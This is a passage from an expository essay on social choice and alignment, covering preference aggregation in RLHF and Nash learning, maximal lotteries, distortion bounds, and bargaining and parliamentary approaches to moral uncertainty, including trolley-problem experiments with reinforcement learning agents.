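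The proposed remedy guarantees only approximate honesty. It estimates how much each labeller values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the behaviour that does best under a pessimistic reading of the estimates. If five labellers give caution weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and the last labeller cannot raise it by claiming a weight of 500. The amount a labeller can still gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee requires that training can adjust each quality independently of the others, which is not true of the two answers in the example. It also requires the median to approach the average as more labellers join, which may not happen if a minority cares much more than everyone else.

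More rules are strategy-proof when people's preferences are restricted. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's payoff is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, which excludes many of the preferences that Gibbard's theorem allows. One rule that is strategy-proof under this assumption is to hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face. Voters gain nothing by exaggerating, because a vote counts only for one side or the other. Random dictatorship is a special case, and the paper shows that a single model can reproduce it to any desired accuracy by varying its answers at random.

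In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in this setting too, when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and the losses there were limited. On the language-model data, from 2,387 annotators, a random dictatorship, RLHF and a rule that maximised the average payoff each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a minimum payoff for everyone prevented this but lowered the average.

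They also find that RLHF is strategy-proof in an idealised case, where annotators always pick the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same choices they did. This is compatible with the two-labeller result because the idealised model picks between two answers with probabilities that track the votes, so a false report only shifts those probabilities against the annotator's own preference. The method in the two-labeller example always picks the answer with the highest total, so one false report can reverse the outcome. Both papers study incentives, and neither tests whether annotators actually lie.

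### Maximal lotteries

Even honest voters can produce a cycle. If 100 people hold the rankings below, A beats B by 10 votes (55 to 45), B beats C by 20 (60 to 40) and C beats A by 30 (65 to 35).

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 35 |
| B, then C, then A | 25 |
| C, then A, then B | 20 |
| C, then B, then A | 20 |

In a majority cycle, every option loses to another in a majority vote. A maximal lottery avoids this because it is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

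The lottery is an equilibrium of a simple game described in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). Two players each name an option, and a randomly chosen voter decides which one wins. The table shows the expected margin for the player who picks the row.

| | Opponent names A | Opponent names B | Opponent names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0 | 10 | −30 |
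| Name B | −10 | 0 | 20 |
| Name C | 30 | −20 | 0 |

One player's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same strategies, so each expects zero in equilibrium. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. Against an opponent who names A, the expected margin is −10b + 30c, which is zero when b = 3c. Against B, it is 10a − 20c, which is zero when a = 2c. The probabilities add up to 1, so a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. Against C, the expected margin is −30a + 20b, which is also zero at these values. So no option or mixture of options can beat this lottery on average.

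If one option, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery picks it for certain. Adding an exact duplicate of an option only splits that option's probability between the two copies. A computer can calculate the lottery quickly from the majority margins alone, even for long lists of options. Chance may or may not be a fair way to settle a question of values, but if the majorities form a cycle, choosing any fixed option means overruling a majority.

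Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. If one of the voters who rank C first, B second and A last reports C, A, B instead, A's margin over B rises from 10 to 12, and the lottery changes to 32.3% for A, 48.4% for B and 19.4% for C. This makes her favourite, C, more likely and her least favourite, A, less likely, so she gains however strongly she feels about B. Oddly, A's probability fell even though she moved A up in her ranking.

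### Reward learning as a Borda count

Standard RLHF never reaches this lottery, because its reward model gives each answer a single score. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r(y) and r(z) are the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Training looks for the scores that best fit the comparisons.

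*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why these reward scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. When the reward scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. An answer with a higher reward score always has a higher predicted average, so it also has a higher Borda score. This holds exactly if there is enough data on every pair and each answer can have its own reward score.

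In the example, B wins 45% of comparisons against A and 60% against C, for an average of 52.5%. C also averages 52.5%, and A averages 45%. The three rules give very different results for the same voters.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Borda count, tie broken at random | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximal lottery | 33% | 50% | 17% |

A Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This may be a good way to compromise between values, though critics say it rewards blandness.

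Its main weakness is that the result depends on which alternatives are on the list. If the list includes a near-copy of A, C beats both versions easily and its average rises to 56.7%, while B loses narrowly to both and drops to 50%. If the list includes a near-copy of C instead, B comes out ahead, by 55% to 51.7%. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the sample can decide which answer gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

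Real reward models also depart from the Borda count. They score all answers with one set of parameters, so fitting those parameters to many comparisons at once can make a model rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers to it. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. Reward learning then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and in the example A, B and C would tie with one win each.

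### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the idea of a maximal lottery to language models. It replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that an annotator would prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle because it does not have to place the answers on a single scale.

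The method then sets up a game between policies. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, and a language model is one example. Each of two policies produces an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that annotators prefer its answer to the other's. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the payoff of policy π against policy π′. The method looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

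max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For one prompt with a short list of answers, the solution is the maximal lottery. If A, B and C were three answers to a moral question, the model would give A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time.

No computer can list every answer that a language model could give, so training approaches the equilibrium through self-play. The model's answers compete with answers from current or earlier versions of itself, and training makes the kinds of answer that win more likely. If A is the best reply to B, B is the best reply to C, and C is the best reply to A, a model that always switched to the best reply would never settle. Averaging over past versions or penalizing change can stop this cycling.

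In practice, developers add such a penalty, for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the sum over answers of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the reference model. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, moving to the maximal lottery costs only 0.09, while always answering B costs 1.10. The payoff of π against π′ becomes

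P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π‖π₀) + τ × KL(π′‖π₀),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. A large τ keeps the model close to its starting point, whatever the annotators prefer.

### How much the comparisons leave out

A vote share does not show how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much can be lost as a result. They give each person a payoff between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that someone who values one answer more than another by d picks the preferred answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−ηd). The number η measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If η = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference (d = 1) picks her favourite 99% of the time, and one with a slight preference (d = 0.2) does so 73% of the time. As η grows, even people with slight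 preferences pick their favourite almost every time, so strong and slight preferences become harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose η = 5, 30% of people value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, and the other 70% value X at 0 and Y at 0.3. X has the higher average value (0.30 compared with 0.21) but wins only about 43% of comparisons. X would also win about 43% if everyone valued Y just 0.06 more than X, in which case Y would be better on average. With one comparison per person, the data would look the same in both cases.

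Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average payoff to the average payoff of the method's result. A distortion of 1 means no loss. The table gives their results for unlimited data and large η.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited distance from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
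| Standard RLHF | Between about η and the order of η² | At least exponential in η, or without any bound, depending on how developers sample the pairs |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning is therefore as good as possible by this standard. The argument is short. Let W be the average payoff from its lottery and W* the average payoff from the best option. For a person who values one answer at u and another at v, let f(u − v) be the margin by which she tends to pick the first, which is 2/(1 + e^−η(u − v)) − 1. This curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is η/2, and it flattens as preferences get stronger. It follows that

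f(u − v) ≤ (η/2) × u − f(1) × v.

Let u be a person's payoff from an answer drawn from the lottery and v her payoff from the best option. Since no option beats the lottery, the average of f(u − v) is at least zero. Averaging both sides gives 0 ≤ (η/2) × W − f(1) × W*, so W*/W is at most η/(2 × f(1)). For η = 5 this bound is 2.53, so the lottery achieves at least 39% of the best possible average.

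This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical losses may be much smaller under either method. It also assumes that people's payoffs can be measured on a common scale from 0 to 1 and added together. Voting was attractive partly because it avoids such comparisons. More information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that in some models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the range of preferences in a population. But Gölz and colleagues show that the η/2 limit still applies to Nash learning and standard RLHF, however many comparisons each person gives, because neither method uses information about who made which comparison.

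Results for lotteries are more encouraging under a different measure of loss, which treats voters and options as points in space and defines each voter's loss as their distance from the chosen option. Suppose X and Y are 2 apart. One voter is exactly at Y, and another is halfway between X and Y but reports a preference for X. The total loss is 3 if X is chosen and 1 if Y is chosen. A rule based only on the votes, one for each option, can't distinguish this case from its mirror image, so if it always picks a single winner, the total loss may be three times the minimum. A coin toss gives an average total loss of 2 in both cases, which is twice the minimum.

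With more voters and options, the best guarantee for rules that always name a single winner is still a factor of 3. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries also have a worst case of 3. Cai and colleagues reach 2.1248 by changing the game behind maximal lotteries, and no rule can get below 2.11264. In a simple version of their game, one player draws several options from a lottery, the other names one, and a random voter picks a favourite among them all. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any option that a maximal lottery might select has a total distance from the voters at most 8.124 times that of the best option.

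### Bare majorities

Without a cycle, a maximal lottery usually isn't random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a population split almost evenly between two answers. If 51% prefer the first answer, both standard RLHF and Nash learning always give it. If two people in a hundred then switch to preferring the second, both methods always give the second. A method meant to respect conflicting values may therefore never give 49% of people the answer they prefer.

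In Nash learning, the penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces the majority's advantage. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and people split 51–49 between them. Nash learning then gives the majority's answer 52% of the time if the penalty's weight, τ, is 0.1, 73% if τ = 0.01 and almost always if τ = 0.001. But developers choose τ mainly to keep the model from changing too much, so it would be a coincidence if their choice also treated minorities fairly.

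Kim and colleagues propose that each answer's probability should instead roughly match the share of people who rank it first. A random dictatorship would do this exactly, but no method can compute it from pairwise comparisons alone. In the cycle above, 35 voters rank A first, 25 rank B first and 40 rank C first. A different population could produce exactly the same margins:

| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
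| A, then B, then C | 15 |
| B, then C, then A | 25 |
| B, then A, then C | 20 |
| C, then A, then B | 40 |

Here only 15 people rank A first, and 45 rank B first. The comparisons do set some limits. Since A beats C in only 35% of comparisons, for example, at most 35% of people can rank A first. The method of Kim and colleagues works out which populations fit the data and then chooses probabilities close to their shares. It guarantees each group's favourite at least some fraction of that group's share, and limits how far a group can push up its favourite by misreporting. They compare it with the three older rules:

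| Rule | Works from pairwise comparisons | Moving an option up never lowers its probability | Reflects first-choice shares | Limits a group's gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | At least partly | Yes |

If 95% of people think an answer is dangerous and 5% prefer it, a proportional model would still give it about one time in twenty, while a maximal lottery would never give it. Kim and colleagues include a setting that moves the result from proportional shares toward the Condorcet winner. Proportional shares seem to suit questions with several tolerable answers better than questions where one side thinks the other's answer does serious harm.

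### Near-copies and shifting populations

Adding a near-duplicate of an option can disturb a maximal lottery, although adding an exact duplicate does not. Suppose someone adds a variant of B that does just as well as B against A and C, and that 51% of people prefer to B. The variant takes all of B's 50% probability. Halpern and colleagues note that this sort of change can happen however similar the two answers are. The change is harmless if the versions differ only in style, but it matters more if the favoured version contains a small factual error or a detail that a minority finds offensive.

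The lottery can also change sharply when the mix of people changes slightly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, where the options are language models. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 60 points. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 60 points, which creates a cycle when they are the majority. If English speakers make up 49% of users, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 the remaining 1%. At 51%, model 1 becomes the Condorcet winner and gets 100%.

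Khalaf and colleagues propose the robust lottery, which maximises the lowest expected margin in any group against any opponent. In this example, it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in both language groups, whichever model it faces. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The result no longer depends on the exact proportion of English speakers.

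They also applied the method to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They divided the votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery picked a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse in some languages than in others. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group. However, it protects only the groups that someone has defined, and it gives a tiny group as much protection as a large one.

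If people do not all need the same answer, a system can avoid some of these conflicts by treating people differently. Suppose half of users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. Any single lottery gives an average payoff of 1/2, but a system that can identify each user's kind can give everyone a payoff of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning in this direction in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns a lottery for each combination of memberships. With enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over the method within any listed group, and the η/2 guarantee then holds for each group separately. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but a very small group still requires a large total sample.

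They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using other ratings to measure the results. In the worst-off group, the best fixed lottery for that group would have had an average payoff 28% higher than Nash learning's, but only 8% higher than the new method's. This is encouraging evidence that the theoretical gains can appear with real preferences, but the study was small, concerned only taste and did not train a language model. It also differs from the two officials' case because they need one rule for everybody's records, while people can drink different coffees.

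## Moral theories as players inside one decision maker

A person torn between moral theories still has to choose one course of action. She may think utilitarianism is probably right, so that only the effects on well-being matter, but still partly believe deontology, according to which some acts, such as killing, are wrong even when they have better results. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. They represent her degree of belief in each theory as a probability, called a credence, and ask what she should do given her credences.

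A decision maker could follow the moral theory she believes most. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) mentions two problems with this. It ignores stakes, so she would choose an act that is slightly better according to a theory with 51% credence, even if it is abhorrent according to one with 49%. Her choice also depends on how she divides up the theories. If she has 60% credence in deontology and 40% in utilitarianism, she follows deontology. If she then notices that deontology comes in two versions and gives each 30%, she has to switch to utilitarianism, even if both versions recommend the same act.

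### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The standard proposal for acting under moral uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is a number representing how strongly that theory favours it. If pᵢ is the person's credence in theory i and uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of a is the sum of pᵢ × uᵢ(a) over all the theories. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this should be the standard way to handle uncertainty about morality because expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts.

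Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, apply the rule to Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good if it pays for deworming pills as it would in a soup kitchen, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of the money to deworming, its choiceworthiness is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The expected choiceworthiness is

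0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

which is highest when d = 100. Deworming gets everything.

This assumes that a point means the same on both theories. Doubling the second theory's numbers would not change how it ranks options and lotteries, but the total would become 460 − 0.8d, and the soup kitchens would get everything. So the rule needs an exchange rate between theories, and it is hard to see where one could come from. Some philosophers believe in a universal scale of choiceworthiness. Critics doubt that a strict deontology, which only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, could share a scale with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. Others set the exchange rate by convention, for example by scaling every theory's scores to have the same range or variance across the options.

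Even with an agreed scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Suppose a donation to one charity would save a child's life, while another charity claims the same donation would save a soul from eternal damnation. If the donor has one-in-a-million credence in the second charity's religion, and a soul is worth a billion lives according to that religion, donating to the second charity has the expected value of a thousand lives. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure that it is always a mistake, since a person who is nearly certain that only consequences matter might still reasonably refuse to kill somebody for a slightly better result.

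### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different picture, which he developed with Ord and called a metaphor. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

With ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore had the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. This gives a minority something to trade, because the majority can no longer be sure of winning. Newberry and Ord base their preferred version on this rule, known as proportional-chances voting, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

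A case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows how this can lead to a compromise. A flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. On Peter Singer's view, all the animals count equally, while on Shelly Kagan's, a canary in this example counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

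| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

(The paper's table gives 16 and 8 for the last row, which do not match the numbers of animals.) Suppose Singer's view has 60% of the delegates. Majority voting would save the canaries. Under proportional-chances voting, if all the delegates vote for their favourite, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 on Singer's view and 7 on Kagan's. Both sides do better if they agree to vote for blocking neither shaft, which is then certain to win.

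If the delegates cannot agree, the person may have to leave the choice to chance. Bostrom avoided this by having the delegates believe that the vote determines each option's chance of being chosen, while the parliament in fact always takes the option with the most votes. This keeps the incentive to compromise, but it requires the delegates to be wrong about the rules. He also admitted that the model was somewhat under-determined. For instance, it does not specify which of several acceptable deals the delegates would reach.

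### Credences as bargaining weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt fill that gap with Nash's bargaining solution. The players are the theories, and the solution is the option or lottery with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where dᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point on theory i. The credences appear as exponents, so a theory with more credence has more influence. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

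For Jane, let the disagreement point combine the worst result for each theory among the efficient options, which is 100 on both. The gains are then 4d and 4(100 − d), and the weighted product is

(4d)^0.6 × (4(100 − d))^0.4.

It is largest when 0.6/d = 0.4/(100 − d), so d = 60. Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. As with Nash's original solution, doubling the second theory's scale would not change the split.

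Many donors would find this more natural than giving everything to one cause. Kaczmarek and colleagues agree, and note that some large philanthropists seem to divide their money roughly this way. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the bargaining solution does not rank dividing the money above an equivalent gamble. A gamble that gives the whole fortune to deworming with probability 0.6 and to soup kitchens otherwise has the same expected choiceworthiness on each theory as the split, so the product is the same. People who want to split their donations would probably be less happy with the gamble, and if so, the formula gives their answer without capturing their reason for it.

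Taking logarithms makes the reason for this behaviour easier to see. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of pᵢ × log(uᵢ − dᵢ). This is an expected value, like expected choiceworthiness, but the logarithm makes each further gain on one theory count for less. The rule is therefore risk-averse about which theory is true, but risk-neutral within each theory about ordinary chances, such as a coin toss.

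### What would happen without agreement

When Luke and Matthew fail to agree, they both play. Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the outcome without agreement, including the worst result for each theory, a random dictatorship weighted by credence, and doing nothing.

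The choice of disagreement point matters even in Jane's simple case. If the money would otherwise go to waste, the disagreement point is 0 on both theories and the gains are 100 + 4d and 500 − 4d. The share for deworming then rises from 60% to 65%.

Their example of a grant-maker shows a further problem with using the worst available result. The grant-maker is undecided between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

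| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three applications, the worst result is 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the other. Eradicating the disease has the largest product of gains over these results, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat experiments lowers the all-species theory's worst result to −50. The product is then 60 × 10 = 600 for cash and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so an application that neither theory recommends funding shifts the money to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest counting only efficient options when finding the worst result. They add that expected choiceworthiness can avoid the same problem by equalising variance over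 efficient options alone, so neither approach has an advantage here.

A badly placed disagreement point can also bring back fanaticism. Suppose a theory held with 99% credence prefers option A to option B by 1 point, but rates B 200 points better than disagreement. On a theory held with 1% credence, A is no better than disagreement, but B is. Choosing A would make the product zero, and the product keeps rising as the chance of B increases to 100%, so B is chosen. The 99% theory loses because its 1-point preference for A is small compared with the 200 points by which B beats disagreement. Bargaining does prevent a theory from dominating just because its numbers are large, since multiplying them all by a billion has no effect.

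Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a disagreement point modelled on a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to its credence and, if there is no deal, spends that share as it likes. Jane's 60/40 split is then the default, and the theories depart from it only when both gain. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. Without a deal, the first would fund fertility treatment and the second contraception, and the donations would cancel out. If both theories put a modest value on bed nets against malaria, the bargaining solution gives all the money to bed nets. This is the same kind of deal as Rebecca and Christopher's over Oxfam, except that both sides are within one person and neither can cheat. The proposal suits decisions about money better than choices such as whether to push a man in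 front of a trolley, where there is nothing to divide.

### One decision or two

The other worry is about how a person groups her decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each cell lists utilitarianism's payoff first.

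| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, each has only two options, which the theories rank in opposite orders. With the worst results as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution to each decision is a lottery whose probabilities match the credences, whatever the stakes. She would toss a coin for each decision, which is worth 0 on average to each theory. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to reduce extinction risk and let two die, which is worth 9 to each theory because it follows each one on the issue where that theory's stakes are higher.

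Deciding all the issues together is clearly better here, but nobody can treat a whole life as one decision, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the theories value the issues separately, because the best choice on each issue is then also part of the best combination. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the grouping problem as the main challenge for bargaining approaches.

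In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, the one that sets its exchange rate between moral theories by convention. In the later journal version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which of the two is better. The difference between them is smaller than it first appears. Bargaining needs no exchange rate, but it does need a disagreement point, and people have little more to guide them in choosing that point than in setting an exchange rate.

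### Theories that vote inside a trained agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, appear to have been the first to try such rules in trained agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agents moved around a small grid containing versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent intervenes. Their rewards came from a utilitarian theory, which counted everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counted only harm the agent caused and added an extra penalty for pushing somebody onto the track.

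| | Push a man onto the track | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is the natural compromise if X is large. Under utilitarianism, it is nearly as good as pushing, and it avoids the worst outcome under deontology.

Their first method, Nash voting, represents each theory with a separate learning program. Each program gets the same voting budget, which it can use to vote for or against any action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory, so training aims at a Nash equilibrium. Despite the name, the method does not use Nash's bargaining solution, and the programs cannot make binding deals.

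Nash voting essentially never chose the compromise, because the theory with more credence got its favourite action, however small its lead. Suppose utilitarianism has 51% credence and each theory has a budget of 1, weighted by its credence. The utilitarian program spends its whole budget on pushing, which adds 0.51 to that action. The deontological program has a weighted budget of 0.49. If it spends v voting against pushing and the rest supporting the diversion, pushing ends up with 0.51 − v and the diversion with 0.49 − v. Pushing wins by 0.02 however the deontological program divides its budget, so the utilitarian program has no incentive to compromise.

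The same thing happened in a simpler version with one person on the side track and no man to push. The theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10, because both programs used their whole vote budgets even when little was at stake. Two changes to the training helped somewhat. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, and the stakes of the second were hidden, the programs sometimes saved votes if the first mattered little. When training did not reveal which theory they would face, the programs could tailor their votes less well, and the agent occasionally chose the compromise.

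The second method, variance voting, removes the tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its preferences. Let Qᵢ(a) be the total choiceworthiness that theory i expects from action a and everything that follows. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of

pᵢ × (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the theory's average score across the available actions and σᵢ measures how widely its scores typically spread across the situations the agent meets. This is expected choiceworthiness with the exchange rate set by equal variance.

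The agent reached the compromise easily under variance voting. In a simplified calculation, the agent faces only the choice in the table, and X varies evenly between 1 and 10, as it did in training. This gives a σ of about 2.29 for utilitarianism and 1.70 for deontology. At X = 10, the agent diverts the trolley whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 14% and 80%. At X = 3, when diverting saves a net total of only one person, the range shrinks to between 57% and 80%.

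Variance voting has the same weakness that the rat experiments exposed. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simpler problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory would choose it, but it stretches the utilitarian scale much more, so the differences between the other actions shrink on that scale. By the same simplified calculation, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from ten people rises from 37% to 78%. The added action did not affect Nash voting.

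Ecoffet and Lehman do not say which method is best. They used toy problems with payoffs they assigned by hand and trained each variant only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. The failure to compromise is still believable because it follows from the voting rules and does not depend on details of the training. Delegates in the parliament have a reason to compromise because the majority might lose, whereas a majority under Nash voting is certain to win.

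### Credences that change with the situation

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) question whether credences should stay fixed while the agent acts. They treat the credence in each theory as the share of a population that favours it, as researchers often do when they apply moral uncertainty to AI. People usually state these preferences about simplified hypothetical cases, but a real robot may have little time to predict consequences. Szabo and Modgil argue that it should then give less weight to theories that rely on such predictions.

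In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can reach only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that may save many diabetics, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot starts with 60% credence in a utilitarianism that calculates every consequence and 40% in a "two-level" version that follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. The two-level version has a rule about saving a person in danger but none about insulin. Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on rushed calculation, then rescale the credences for each room so that they sum to 1.

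| | Left room: credence | Left room: choiceworthiness | Right room: credence | Right room: choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories favour the one on the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, if context can freely shift the credences for each option.

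They do not think this is a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses in the total. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women overall, even though several departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Likewise, the right room wins because most of its weight falls on the theory that gives high scores to both rooms.

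Unlike admission rates, choiceworthiness has no real zero, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Subtracting 4 from both of the two-level theory's scores would not change its preferences, but the totals would become 0.6 for the left room and −0.87 for the right, and the robot would go left. If credences are the same for every option, such a shift changes every total equally and never affects the choice. Letting credences differ between options therefore requires theories to share a zero point as well as a unit, which makes the original comparison problem harder. A robot that distrusts its forecast about the insulin could instead lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin would save, without changing its credences in the moral theories.

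## AI agents that act for different values

A developer who trains one model on conflicting feedback, or gives one agent several moral theories, has to decide how to combine the different views. When separate AI systems serve different people, nobody makes that decision for all of them. For example, two companies might each deploy a system to negotiate for them without first agreeing on what counts as a fair deal. The outcome then depends on how the systems respond to each other.

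### Agents with different standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with small learning agents. In one game, the agents repeatedly play a lopsided version of the two officials' problem.

| | Second agent: B | Second agent: S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent: S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

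Both agreements are Pareto efficient equilibria. B is better by a utilitarian standard because its total payoff is higher (5 compared with 4). S is better by an egalitarian standard because the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss between them maximises the Nash product and gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. In the officials' game, the payoffs are mirror images, so the fair coin satisfies all three standards. Here the standards conflict, and agents trained on different ones have what Stastny and colleagues call a normative disagreement.

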